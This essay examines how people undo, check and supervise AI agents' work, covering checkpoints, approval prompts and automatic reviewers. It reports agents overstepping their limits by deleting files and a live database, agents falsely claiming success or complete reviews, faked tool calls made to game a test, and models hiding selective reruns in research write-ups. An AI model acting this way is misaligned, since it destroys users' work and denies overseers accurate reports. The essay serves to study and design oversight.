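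Both companies tell programmers to keep using Git, a program that records a project's history, because checkpoints are temporary. But Git protects only work the programmer has committed, meaning saved to that history. In another forum thread, *Cursor IDE silently runs git stash + git reset HEAD*, a user reported losing all uncommitted changes during an agent session. The reply attributed this to an apparent bug that made Cursor run Git commands without asking. One command had stored the changes separately, so the user could probably recover them, but only after learning where to look.

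Google's Gemini CLI, a command-line agent, copies the whole project instead of individual files. The guide *Checkpointing* explains that the program saves this copy to a second, hidden Git repository just before a tool call, and also saves the conversation and the call itself. A restore brings back the files and the conversation and proposes the same call again, so the user can run it, change it or ignore it. Tabnine's command-line agent works the same way. Docker's *Snapshots* describes a similar system that records the agent's working folder between turns and has its own undo command.

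| Agent | What it saves | When | What a restore leaves as it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Each file that its editing tools are about to change | A checkpoint at every request | Most changes by shell commands and subagents; linked files |
| Cursor | The agent's changes to the code | At every request that leads to changes | The user's own edits |
| Gemini CLI, Tabnine | All project files, the conversation and the pending tool call | Before the tool call | Anything outside the project |
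| Docker's agent | The working folder | At turn boundaries | Anything other than files on disk |

Restoring a snapshot of a whole folder should also undo changes that shell commands made inside it, if the program took the snapshot before the commands ran. No design in the table covers outside services. If the agent has emailed a customer or deleted records from a cloud database, restoring the project's files doesn't reverse those actions. It can also create a new problem, because the old code may not work with a database that the agent has already converted to a new format.

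### Files lost in autumn 2026

In September 2026 a developer reported that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. The agent had been repairing software that analyzes historical stock-options data and had finished most of its jobs successfully, according to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*. Antipov (2026) gives the fullest account in *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов*.

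The developer had asked the agent to refresh a mirror, a second copy of the project. The agent found that the existing script couldn't update the mirror in place, so it wrote a replacement that would first delete the old copy. That copy contained 614 junctions, Windows links that look like ordinary folders but lead to other places on the disk. According to the developer's analysis, the script should have removed the links themselves, but it followed them and deleted the contents of folders in the working project.

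According to its log, the script deleted 55,550 files, of which only 7,332 belonged to the old mirror. By the time the agent told the developer that it had broken something, the script had finished. It had been deleting about 470 project files a second, so even a user watching the screen could have lost thousands before stopping it.

All of this rests on the developer's own account, and Antipov notes that nobody has independently confirmed the size of the loss. The original Reddit post is gone too, as TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* mentions. The mechanism is plausible, though, and it defeats most of the usual safeguards:

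- Claude Code's checkpoints would have brought back at most the files that its editing tools had changed, because a script did the deleting.
- The project's Git history was no help because the script also damaged the folder that contained it.
- A sandbox, which limits the files that commands can reach, would have helped only by keeping the script out of the live project. Claude Code's built-in sandbox doesn't run on Windows without an added Linux system. Besides, a coding agent often needs to change the live project.
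- A snapshot of the live folder, stored elsewhere and taken just before the script ran, should have restored nearly everything.
- An up-to-date copy on a remote server would have restored all the work up to the last upload. The developer admitted not having one.

A disposable copy contains mistakes only if it is as separate from the original as people think. The mirror was meant to be disposable, but junctions connected it to the original, so deleting the mirror meant deleting the original too.

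William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to renumber pages, and it deleted a year of lecture notes on constitutional law and his entire current syllabus. He recovered the files through Dropbox, an online storage service, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages*. This was possible because Dropbox keeps deleted files for a while. A synced copy alone might not have helped, because syncing also copies deletions. Baude didn't need any skill with Git or checkpoints, so this kind of protection suits ordinary users well.

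The third loss apparently didn't involve an agent. In October the Swedish newspaper *Aftonbladet* reported that a production company had given an AI agent access to its servers, and that the agent had deleted the finished edit of a season of *The Challenge Sverige* five weeks before its premiere. *Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show's Entire Season* (Prada, 2026) repeats the claim. *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) reports that the broadcaster, TV4, investigated and found that human error was to blame and no AI was involved.

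TV4's program director said that a backup had failed. A working backup would have restored the edit no matter who or what deleted it. The raw footage survived, so the producers can edit the series again, but that hardly counts as undoing the deletion. *Aftonbladet* put the loss at hundreds of days of work, according to Euronews' *Did an AI agent delete an entire season* (2026), and the premiere has moved to 2027.

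### When an agent can't tell what happened

To undo an action, an agent first has to know whether the action took effect. Suppose the traveler's agent presses "confirm" on the Friday flight and the connection drops before the airline replies. The agent sees the same error message whether or not the booking went through, so it can't tell whether trying again will buy a second seat or doing nothing will leave the traveler without a flight.

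Wang (2026) studied this problem experimentally in *Callability Is Not Operability*. A tool is callable if an agent can send it a valid request, and operable if the agent can also work out what to do next when something goes wrong. Wang calls an interface ambiguous when two different histories look identical to the agent and no single next step is safe after both. A better model may guess right more often, but it can't guarantee the right choice because it can't tell which history occurred.

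The airline's system could let the agent look up the booking, so that the agent can tell the two histories apart. Or it could make retrying safe in both cases. If the agent attaches a unique number to its request, the airline's server can recognize a repeat and ignore it. Programmers call a request idempotent if repeating it has no further effect.

In each comparison, Wang changed only the interface between the agent and its tools, and kept the task, starting data, failure and model the same. After tests with scripted agents, Wang ran the experiment on Qwen 3.7 Plus, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol and got 2,385 results. The table gives the pooled differences in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals for those that varied.

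| Failure | What the better interface adds | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Something interrupts a call | A way to resume the same call | Recovery up by 100 points |
| The agent's program loses its record of the call | A record stored outside the program | Recovery up by 100 points |
| An action takes effect but the reply is lost | Protection against repeating the action | Duplicate actions down by 56.9 points (37.5 to 76.4) |
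| Data or permissions change before the action | Conditions that block an outdated action | Unsafe actions down by 50.0 points (30.6 to 68.1) |
| A tool reports the wrong result | A way to check the actual state | False closing claims down by 27.8 points (18.1 to 37.5) |

"Recovery" here means finishing an interrupted call, not reversing a completed one. The two 100-point differences are close to automatic, because an agent with no way to resume a call can't resume it.

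The other rows are more informative, since a careful agent could have avoided some of these errors without help, as GPT-5.6 Sol did. Its closing claims were already cautious, and being able to check results made no difference to them, but it reduced false claims by 35.4 points for Qwen and 47.9 for DeepSeek. GPT-5.6 Sol also gained less from protection against duplicates. Better models may therefore need some of these features less, although all three models needed the ability to resume.

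Wang deliberately caused these failures, so the percentages don't show how often they happen in ordinary use. Most of the tests also ran in simulated systems. When Wang repeated the safety tests on a persistent database, the weaker interfaces led to nine duplicate actions and three unsafe ones, and the stronger interfaces led to none. Such results support building the safeguards into airline and payment systems, since preventing a duplicate avoids the need for a refund.

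### Transactions for agents

For decades, databases have had a more ambitious form of protection called a transaction, which groups several changes so that either all take effect or none do. Wang mentions two 2026 systems, Atomix and Cordon, that bring this idea to agents. Their mechanisms include holding actions back until they are ready to take effect and compensating for actions that already have.

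For the Lisbon traveler, an agent with transactions could prepare the new booking, the cancellation of the old one and the message to the hotel without sending any of them. It would book the new flight first. If that failed, it could discard the other two, and nothing would have changed. But if the flight went through and the hotel then refused the new date, the agent could not simply undo the booking. It would have to compensate by canceling the flight or looking for another hotel.

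Someone also has to specify, for every tool, whether it is safe to repeat an action, whether the system can hold it back and what would compensate for it. Wang acknowledges that developers may have to supply this information by hand, because existing systems don't always provide it. A company could do this for a customer-service agent with twenty tools. But an agent that uses any website through a browser encounters "confirm" buttons with no description of how to reverse the actions they trigger, so the most open-ended agents would benefit least from transactions.

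### A world without version history

Open-ended agents may be able to satisfy Shneiderman's principle, but it is hard. The world has no version history, so nobody can restore an airline's seat map or a customer's opinion to what it was yesterday. Designers also can't write undo commands for actions they can't list in advance.

Irreversible actions are a weak objection to agents in particular, because other tools have them too. In Shneiderman's driving example, the driver can turn the wheel back but can't undo a collision. An email program with a perfect undo command for drafts still can't take back the messages it sends. Few useful tools would pass if every consequence had to be reversible. The principle is more reasonable when read as a requirement that designers make actions reversible where they can and take extra care with the rest.

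Some of the actions an agent takes on outside services can be undone. Banks, airlines and shops keep detailed records, and they already offer refunds and corrections because people make mistakes. Online documents and storage services often keep old versions, which is how Baude got his notes back. A company can make its agent's work much easier to undo by choosing services like these.

Defenders of delegation can add that employers accept the same risk from human assistants, who also can't take back a letter once it is sent. The comparison is fair if the agent makes mistakes about as rarely as a good assistant and is as likely to check before an important step. The coding agent that deleted 48,000 files was running what looked like a routine cleanup and did not recognize it as an important step.

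The objection identifies a difference between agents and ordinary tools. Someone who presses "send" in an email program knows the action is final, but an agent's user may not know when the agent is about to do something final. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of agent actions are irreversible, but at that rate a task with 100 actions would include nearly one on average.

### What containment costs

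Containment keeps an agent away from the parts of the world that have no version history to restore. A coding agent, for example, can work on a copy of the project, on a machine with no access to the company's customers or live database. The programmer then merges the result into the original if they like it, or deletes the copy if they don't.

This adds little work for programmers, since many of them already review changes before merging them. It is more of a burden for the Lisbon traveler. A contained agent can search for flights, fill in the booking form and draft a message to the hotel, but the traveler has to submit the booking and send the message. If they are asleep when the only Friday morning seat comes up, the agent can't buy it. Full containment would remove most of the job of an airline's customer-service agent, which is to change bookings and issue refunds. The agent could only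 suggest what a human employee should do.

Partial containment limits the damage an agent can do while still letting it act. The traveler could give the agent a payment card with a $600 limit and allow it to book only refundable fares. An office could hold its agent's outgoing mail for ten minutes, and a software company could release an agent's changes to 1% of its customers first. But refundable fares cost more, the hold delays urgent messages, and the 1% still get any faulty changes.

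Restricting what an agent can change also doesn't stop it from revealing private information. An agent that can read a mailbox and open websites could type a password into the wrong page without altering any files. Preventing that would mean blocking its access to the mailbox or the web, and the traveler's agent needs both to find the booking and replace the flight.

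## Whether agents tell users what they have done

Users can only undo a mistake they know about. Under Shneiderman's principles, a system should acknowledge each user action, show its progress and report when it has finished, as an elevator does. Agents seem to do much more, since many describe each step as they take it and end with a summary.

An agent's completion report is written by the same model that did the work, so it can be wrong even when the work is fine, and it can describe a failure as a success. Progress displays such as the task lists in some coding agents have the same weakness, because the model itself marks the items as done. A thermostat's temperature reading comes from a sensor, which can break but isn't affected by the temperature the owner asked for.

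*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) points out that research on trust in automation has never had to deal with whether an agent tells users what it has done, because it assumed that a designer had decided what the display would show.

### Logs, accounts and evidence

Users can learn what an agent did in three ways. The program that runs the model can log every tool call and its result, the model can generate a description of its steps, and the user can examine evidence such as test results, screenshots or the differences between two versions of a file. The trace that a product shows often mixes log entries with the model's description.

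*Terminal Is All You Need* (De Masi, 2026) describes a small coding task that produces all three kinds of feedback. A programmer asks an agent to fix a login bug. The agent finds that the code doesn't handle the case where no user exists, adds two lines and runs the project's 14 tests, which all pass. The table ranks the feedback from most to least trustworthy.

| Feedback | In the login task | What it can establish | What it can miss |
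|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence the user can check | The two added lines; the test results; an attempt to log in as an unknown user | Whether the program works in the cases tried | Cases that nobody tries |
| Log recorded by the software | Entries showing that the agent opened the file, edited it and ran the tests | What the agent did and what came back | Whether it did the right thing |
| The agent's own account | A message that it found the missing check and fixed the bug | What the agent claims, so that the user can check it | Anything the model leaves out or gets wrong |

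Evidence ranks highest because it shows the state of the program itself. But it can be incomplete. For example, 14 passing tests don't show what happens when an unknown user tries to log in unless one of them covers that case. Tests the agent wrote deserve less weight, because a misunderstanding that led to errors in the code may have led to errors in the tests too.

The log is a good record of what the agent did because the model normally doesn't write it, but an agent with enough access might tamper with it. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) mentions an incident in which agents were trying to game a test, and METR found clear signs of faked tool calls in at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts.

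The agent's account of what it did is the easiest to read but the least reliable. *Failure-Transparent Agents* (2026) distinguishes two errors in such accounts. False success is an unsupported claim that something worked, such as "the tests pass" after the testing program has crashed. Fabricated detail is specific content that the agent had no way of knowing, such as a description of a missing attachment.

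### The deleted database at Replit

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an app with an agent from the programming platform Replit. After nine days the agent deleted the app's live database, which held records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,190 companies. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, meaning nothing was supposed to change, and by SaaStr's count the agent had received eleven warnings in capital letters. But Replit had no way to enforce a freeze.

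When Lemkin questioned the agent, it admitted to running unauthorized commands and called the deletion "a catastrophic failure on my part", Fortune (2025) reported. It also wrongly told him that a rollback wouldn't work, but Lemkin got the data back. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote at the time that the service had backups and a one-click restore, according to NDTV.

SaaStr calls the false statement deception, but the agent may just have made up an answer, since by SaaStr's own account it had no access to Replit's documentation on backups. Its statement that it had "panicked" after seeing empty query results may also be made up, because the model produced that explanation afterwards, in reply to a question.

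Replit made several changes:

- It separated the development database, where the agent works by default, from the live one. The separation was in beta within days, according to Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion*, and Replit's documentation now describes the two databases as running on different infrastructure.
- It extended its checkpoints to include the state of the database.
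- It added a planning mode. In its present form, the agent drafts a task list before it touches any code or data, as Real Python describes.
- It gave the agent access to the documentation on restoring data.

Only the last change directly improves what the agent tells its users. The others limit the damage an agent can do or make it easier to repair, which was probably the right priority. Lemkin told Fortune that, in hindsight, he would have challenged the agent's statement. But a challenge is only useful if the user has another source to check the statement against.

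### How often agents falsely report success

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) compared agents' closing messages with what had happened in the database. It used 9,876 recorded runs of a simulated customer-service test, with models such as Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. The test is the successor to the one that Rabanser and colleagues used. Agents falsely claimed success at the end of 45% of the failed runs in the airline tasks and 47% of those in the retail tasks. For example, an agent might confirm a refund that the database had no record of.

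These figures imply that about 12% of the success messages in these two groups of tasks were false, assuming that every successful run also ended with a claim of success. The share is well below half because the agents completed most of the tasks, but it is still far too high for a customer waiting for a refund.

In a third group of tasks, on telecom problems, the simulated customer could check the result independently, and only 3% of failures ended with a false claim. This suggests that agents make fewer false claims when someone else can check the outcome, but no other group allowed this, and Advani accepts that more such groups are needed to establish the cause.

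Companies often have another model judge whether an agent succeeded. Advani tested five models as judges and scored them on how often they rated a false success as more suspicious than a real one. Guessing would score 0.5, and no judge scored above 0.65, even when given the full task requirements. Confident closing messages misled them. A simple classifier trained on word patterns scored 0.83. In a study by Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, a model that compared agents' claims with the log accepted 37 of the 63 claims that a human reader rejected. The judges in both studies are now old models, and newer ones may do better.

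Smyth and colleagues tested newer agents, including Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, but none from the GPT-6 generation. They planted defects in sets of files and asked 12 models to review the files in five scenarios, such as a security audit of a billing service, and to describe the scope of the review. All the files fitted into each model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. They counted a file as opened if the agent had seen even one line that appeared only in that file.

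| What the agent did and reported | Share of 1,140 runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Opened every file | 32.1% | 32.4% |
| Left files unopened and admitted it | 13.3% | 76.8% |
| Left files unopened and didn't mention it | 18.7% | 42.0% |
| Left files unopened and claimed a complete review | 35.9% | 58.2% |

More than half of all runs ended with a misleading report. Agents that disclosed gaps missed the most defects, but their users knew that someone still had to check the unopened files. Among runs with unopened files, the share with misleading reports ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. More capable models disclosed unopened files no more often than weaker models from the same company.

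These rates would be lower for easier work. Smyth and colleagues made the scenarios demanding partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behavior. They suspect, but didn't test, that training is the cause, because if a grader sees only a convincing final report, a model can earn the same reward for claiming to have finished as for finishing. To correct false claims by its o3 model, OpenAI had earlier given it impossible tasks and rewarded it for admitting failure, but the later GPT-5.6 models still gave misleading reports in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews.

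### Reports that are misleading but true

A report can mislead without containing a false statement. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which the research group Epoch AI asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a method for training language models. Each model had 3,000 hours of computing on specialized chips. The researchers compared the results with a recent human invention that the models had not seen. Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Fable 5's produced no gain.

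The models' write-ups made their research look better than it was. Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs so that random variation would make their methods look better. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model it was training. Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's omitted them. Both write-ups described the methods in detail but barely acknowledged the existing work behind them. Owen and Bye conclude that a person would have to check all such research carefully, which takes away much of the benefit of delegating it. Their evidence comes from a single research task, but they found the problem by reading the transcripts, which a busy user would rarely do.

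All completion reports leave out some of what the agent did, and they usually should. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich analyzed 5,851 real sessions with coding agents, most of them with Claude Code. Sessions with any actions averaged about 65 actions, and the final reports mentioned roughly one in eleven. Few programmers would want to read about the rest, many of which only open a file or search for a word.

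More worryingly, reports from sessions that later needed human correction were just as sparse as the others, so users can't treat a sparse report as a warning. The reports also resembled the agent's original plan more closely as the work departed from it, so an agent that reports following its plan may only be restating the plan.

### Whether people find errors in traces

If the summary can mislead, the user can read the full trace instead. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar et al., 2026) tested how well this works in three studies with Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research system whose agent uses a web browser and lists its steps beside screenshots. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

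In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once. They and the agent got a pizza order wrong in one of nine attempts, a list of tuna appetizers wrong in five of ten, and the savings from annual aquarium passes wrong in ten of twelve. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it, and only three participants noticed. The participant with the wrong pizza order had read in the trace that the cart contained three new items and believed it, although the browser showed two.

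For the second study, the researchers designed three shorter summaries of finished tasks. Participants recognized 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a cited explanation, and 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants used each design on different tasks, so the comparison is rough. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's steps had seemed reasonable.

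The third study added the checklist to the trace and linked each item to the relevant text and screenshots. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with the standard trace and four with the new interface. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants had about five minutes per answer and could search the web.

| Result | Standard trace | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 73% | 77% |
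| Average time per answer | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
| Average time when they caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence (1 to 7) | 4.2 | 4.6 |
| Average confidence when they accepted a wrong answer | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The four-point gain in accuracy amounts to two judgments out of 48. Working back from the published averages, participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either interface, so the gain came only from rejecting two fewer correct answers. The new interface also made them more confident when they were wrong, perhaps because of its green check marks, which appeared whenever the agent reported in its trace that it had met a requirement. With so few participants, the time savings are uncertain too. The researchers wrote the annotations by hand, so an automatic version might do worse.

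Programmers can run an agent's code as well as read its description of it, which should make checking easier. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people a coding agent and six short Python tasks each. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code had a defect that the study's automatic checks did not catch. The instructions warned participants that code could pass the checks and still be wrong.

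Participants fixed these hidden defects in only 28 of 71 tasks. In 79% of the tasks where they failed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Successful tasks took 10.8 minutes on average, compared with 5.8 minutes for failed ones.

In 65 of the 71 tasks, participants went beyond the required checks, but what they did was often too general to help, such as repeating the supplied example or asking the agent to look over its own code. In one task, the agent's billing code ignored refunds. Entering a charge and an equal refund would have exposed the error at once, because the balance should have been zero. In five tasks, participants produced evidence of the defect but failed to recognize it.

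After seeing the results of their first three tasks, participants fixed 51% of the hidden defects in the second round, up from 28%. Some of the inattention was also a sensible choice. One participant said that the tasks felt unimportant and that they would check serious work more carefully. The defects were artificial and varied greatly in difficulty, so the 39% overall success rate is weak evidence about everyday programming. But developers also rely on passing tests outside the laboratory. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, 2026) found developers treating test results as guarantees that an agent's code was correct.

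### The case for the terminal

De Masi is more optimistic about agents that work through text. Competing companies have built their coding agents around a stream of text in a terminal, or something like one, and De Masi argues that this is no coincidence. Language models read and write text, so an agent can act without first interpreting a picture of the screen. Users can give instructions in ordinary language instead of memorizing commands. The same stream carries the conversation, the agent's explanations, a chronological record and the requests for approval, so users can see the work without a separate monitoring tool.

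The last point is strong, because a programmer can read the exact command an agent ran, copy it and run it again, whereas a recording of mouse clicks is much harder to inspect. A comparison of two versions of a file is also close to what Shneiderman wanted, because it shows the object the user cares about and exactly what changed.

However, the popularity of terminal agents is weak evidence that people can oversee them well. Companies may have chosen text because models handle it well, which is De Masi's first point. A text stream also puts all three kinds of feedback in one place, often in the same typeface. In the login example, a user may not be able to tell whether the line announcing that 14 tests passed is output from the testing program, which would be good evidence, or a sentence from the model, which would be only a claim.

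The user studies also suggest that people won't necessarily find errors just because the record is in front of them. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants could see and run the code but still missed most of the hidden defects. Magentic-UI's users had every step in writing and found the text repetitive and tiring. Neither study used a terminal agent, so they don't refute De Masi, who proposes a direct test in which people oversee the same task through a text stream and through a graphical replay. Until someone runs it, the terminal's advantage is that the information is there for anyone who looks, which helps an expert investigating a known problem much more than someone glancing at a finished job.

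### Making reports short and trustworthy

Agents easily meet the literal requirement for feedback, and they can produce more of it than anyone will read. Making feedback both short and trustworthy is much harder, because a full log is trustworthy but long, and the agent's shorter summary may be wrong. In Shneiderman's elevator example, the floor number is both short and trustworthy.

Designers could narrow the gap by having software write the factual part of the completion report. Smyth and colleagues' program worked out which files each agent had opened from the record of tool calls, without using a model to judge. A product could do the same and print "opened 31 of 40 files" above the agent's summary. It could also list the files that changed, the tests that ran and any commands that are hard to reverse. The list of hard-to-reverse commands would usually be empty or very short, because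 in the sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied, 0.3% of actions matched a pattern for irreversible commands, or about one action for every five sessions.

When an agent does work outside the user's computer, the best short evidence of that work comes from the other party. For the Lisbon traveler, an airline's confirmation is better evidence than the agent's statement that it has booked the flight, and a reply from the hotel would show whether it had received the new date. An agent could attach these messages to its report instead of describing them.

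However, software can only report what it can count or record, such as whether an agent opened every file. It cannot establish that the agent understood them. In Smyth and colleagues' scenarios, the agents that opened every file still missed about a third of the planted defects.

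## Approving, interrupting and taking over an agent's work

A completion report comes too late to prevent a mistake. For that, users need some control while the agent is working, and products offer it in four forms:

- Approval: the agent stops before an action, and the user allows or refuses it. The Lisbon traveler sees the flight and its price before the agent pays.
- Interruption: the user stops the agent partway through or sends it a correction. The traveler notices that it is comparing Saturday flights and tells it to go back to Friday.
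- Takeover: the user operates the browser or keyboard in the agent's place. The traveler types in a card number and then hands the browser back.
- Standing permissions: the user decides in advance what the agent may do without asking. It may read the traveler's email, for example, but never send any.

An approval prompt protects users even when they are away, because the agent waits for an answer, whereas interruption works only if the user is watching or checks back in time.

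### Operator and ChatGPT agent

OpenAI built Operator on the assumption that its user would be nearby. Before adding safeguards, the company gave the model 100 tasks like those it expected users to request, such as purchases and email management. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) lists 13 errors that caused some nuisance. A user could have corrected eight of them within minutes. The other five were harder to undo or potentially serious. They included an email to the wrong person and a medication reminder with the wrong date.

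OpenAI trained Operator to ask for confirmation before it completed a purchase, sent an email or otherwise changed something in the world. In a test on 607 tasks, it asked in 92% of the cases where it should have. On email services and other sensitive sites, a "watch mode" paused the agent whenever the user became inactive or left the page. OpenAI said at the launch that users took over the browser to enter passwords and payment details, and that Operator took no screenshots while they did. Operator also refused some tasks, such as banking transactions.

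OpenAI estimated that these measures, mainly the confirmations, reduced the risk from the model's mistakes by about 90%. For that estimate to hold, users would have to catch nearly every mistake that a confirmation showed them, because Operator asked for confirmation only 92% of the time.

ChatGPT agent kept the same design in July 2025. It asked for confirmation in 91% of the relevant cases, a figure that OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) calls an underestimate. For the most critical cases, such as payments, the rate was 99.9% to 100%. Once the agent used its visual browser in an email or bank account, watch mode stayed on for the rest of the task. The agent sometimes went ahead when it asked for feedback and got none, according to the AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent*.

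This supervision took time. Futurism quoted an early user of Operator who found it "simply too slow" and was annoyed that it didn't ask for help when it clearly needed to.

### What current products do

ChatGPT agent is no longer available, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* help page directs users to ChatGPT Work. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* explains that ChatGPT Work's browser runs on a remote computer and keeps going after the user closes their own browser. It pauses when it needs information, a sign-in or a confirmation, and it still asks before making bookings and payments. The user can take over from a phone through a link. ChatGPT Work keeps the confirmations and takeover that Operator had, but the user no longer has to stay at the screen.

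Standing permissions have become more common. By default, ChatGPT asks before it visits a new website, but users can let it check addresses itself or allow it to visit every site, which OpenAI advises against. Mistral's agent, also called Work, lets users approve an action once or for the rest of the session, according to Mistral's *Safety and approvals*. Claude's browser extension can ask about actions, have an automatic reviewer check them, or skip all checks, but Anthropic requires approval for every action on certain websites.

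### Approval fatigue

Coding agents can ask for approval far more often than Operator did. Claude Code originally asked by default before running a command or changing a file, which could mean hundreds of prompts a day. People who see that many prompts tend to stop reading them, a problem known as approval fatigue. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a system that sends its reviewer five requests a day with one that sends five hundred. A reviewer with five hundred requests will probably approve a malicious action near the end of them, because the reviewer is tired and used to clicking "approve".

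Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). This rate alone doesn't show that they are careless, since most commands are harmless. OpenAI's automatic reviewer approves about 99% of the requests it receives, and fatigue can't explain its approvals. The settings users choose are stronger evidence of carelessness. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks, and 62% of users have either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

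Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of these, 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review, as did 61% of those who carefully reviewed most of the agent's code. By type of action, the share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools. Developers who gave agents more autonomy also tended to look less closely at the approval requests they still received.

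Developers who knew about the risks didn't review agents' work more closely either. Among those who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, since heavy users may both hear of more problems and approve more actions. The sample was not representative, and the answers are the developers' own estimates.

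Even an attentive user may not be able to judge a request. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzed 290 reports of agents damaging files. Automatic approval played a part in 80 of them, and in 31 the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. A request to run a short script can look routine whatever the script contains. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the action itself may not contain the information a user needs. For example, sending a colleague a spreadsheet looks harmless unless the user remembers that the agent added everyone's salaries to it an hour earlier.

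### The experiment with 1,053 developers

To measure how well people review approval prompts, Anthropic hired 1,053 developers through a research vendor. The developers worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. The vendor recorded whether the developer approved the dangerous command, which didn't run in either case.

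Developers refused only 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic's automatic reviewer, a model that allows or blocks actions in place of approval prompts, blocked 937 of the 1,053, or 89%. The developers refused only six commands that the reviewer allowed, so requiring approval from both would have stopped 943.

Fatigue explains only part of this result. The developers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, so they approved about 83% even when they had seen few prompts.

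The developers had no project of their own to lose, so they had less reason to be careful than someone with a live database. Anthropic also makes the automatic reviewer that did much better, and the test included only clearly dangerous commands. Still, Anthropic also found less serious harm with the automatic reviewer when it compared real sessions. Among sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database. With the automatic reviewer, the share was 2.4%. But a model graded the harm, and people who choose manual approval may do different work.

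People did much better in an independent experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). In it, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email and travel. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 lounge pass. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these overreaches.

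Yan's participants saw only a few prompts, written in plain language, and their only task was to read them. The assistant also overstepped often enough that they had reason to expect it, whereas Anthropic's developers saw one dangerous command among dozens of routine ones. The studies differ in too many ways to identify the cause, but approval seems to work better when requests are rare and easy to understand. Some of Yan's participants may also have approved an extra action because they wanted it. Among those who approved every action themselves, almost 90% let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight.

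Yan also tested standing permissions. One group set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. When prompted, they approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions, and overall they blocked only about 40%. Perhaps setting rules made them less wary. They felt about as much in control as the other groups.

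### How an automatic reviewer works

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how the reviewer decides:

1. The agent proposes an action. If it only reads files or edits one inside the project, Claude Code carries it out without review.
2. Other actions, such as shell commands and web requests, normally go to a fast filter that leans toward blocking.
3. If the filter objects, the reviewing model reasons through the action and makes the final decision.
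4. Claude Code carries out the action if the model allows it. If not, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way.
5. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to approve an action. The original version of the reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions by agents working for Anthropic's staff, and missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone too far. Anthropic found that in these misses the reviewer had usually identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For instance, a programmer who asks an agent to tidy up a proposed change hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

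OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, uses an automated reviewer only when the agent tries to act outside its sandbox. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, describe an example from use inside OpenAI in which 720 of 10,000 actions needed review. The reviewer approved 713 and refused seven. The agent found another way in four of the refused cases, so the user got three prompts instead of 720. The reviewer caught 90.3% of artificial test cases in which agents went too far. Trębacz and colleagues warn against treating it as a guarantee, because testers were able to mislead it.

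### Why the reviewer became the default

On August 14, 2026, Anthropic made the automatic reviewer the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. It argued that the reviewer was safer than a typical user clicking through prompts. It also wanted agents to work for hours without stopping. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default. In October the company announced the same default for most Claude apps on these plans, although its published test results were for Claude Code.

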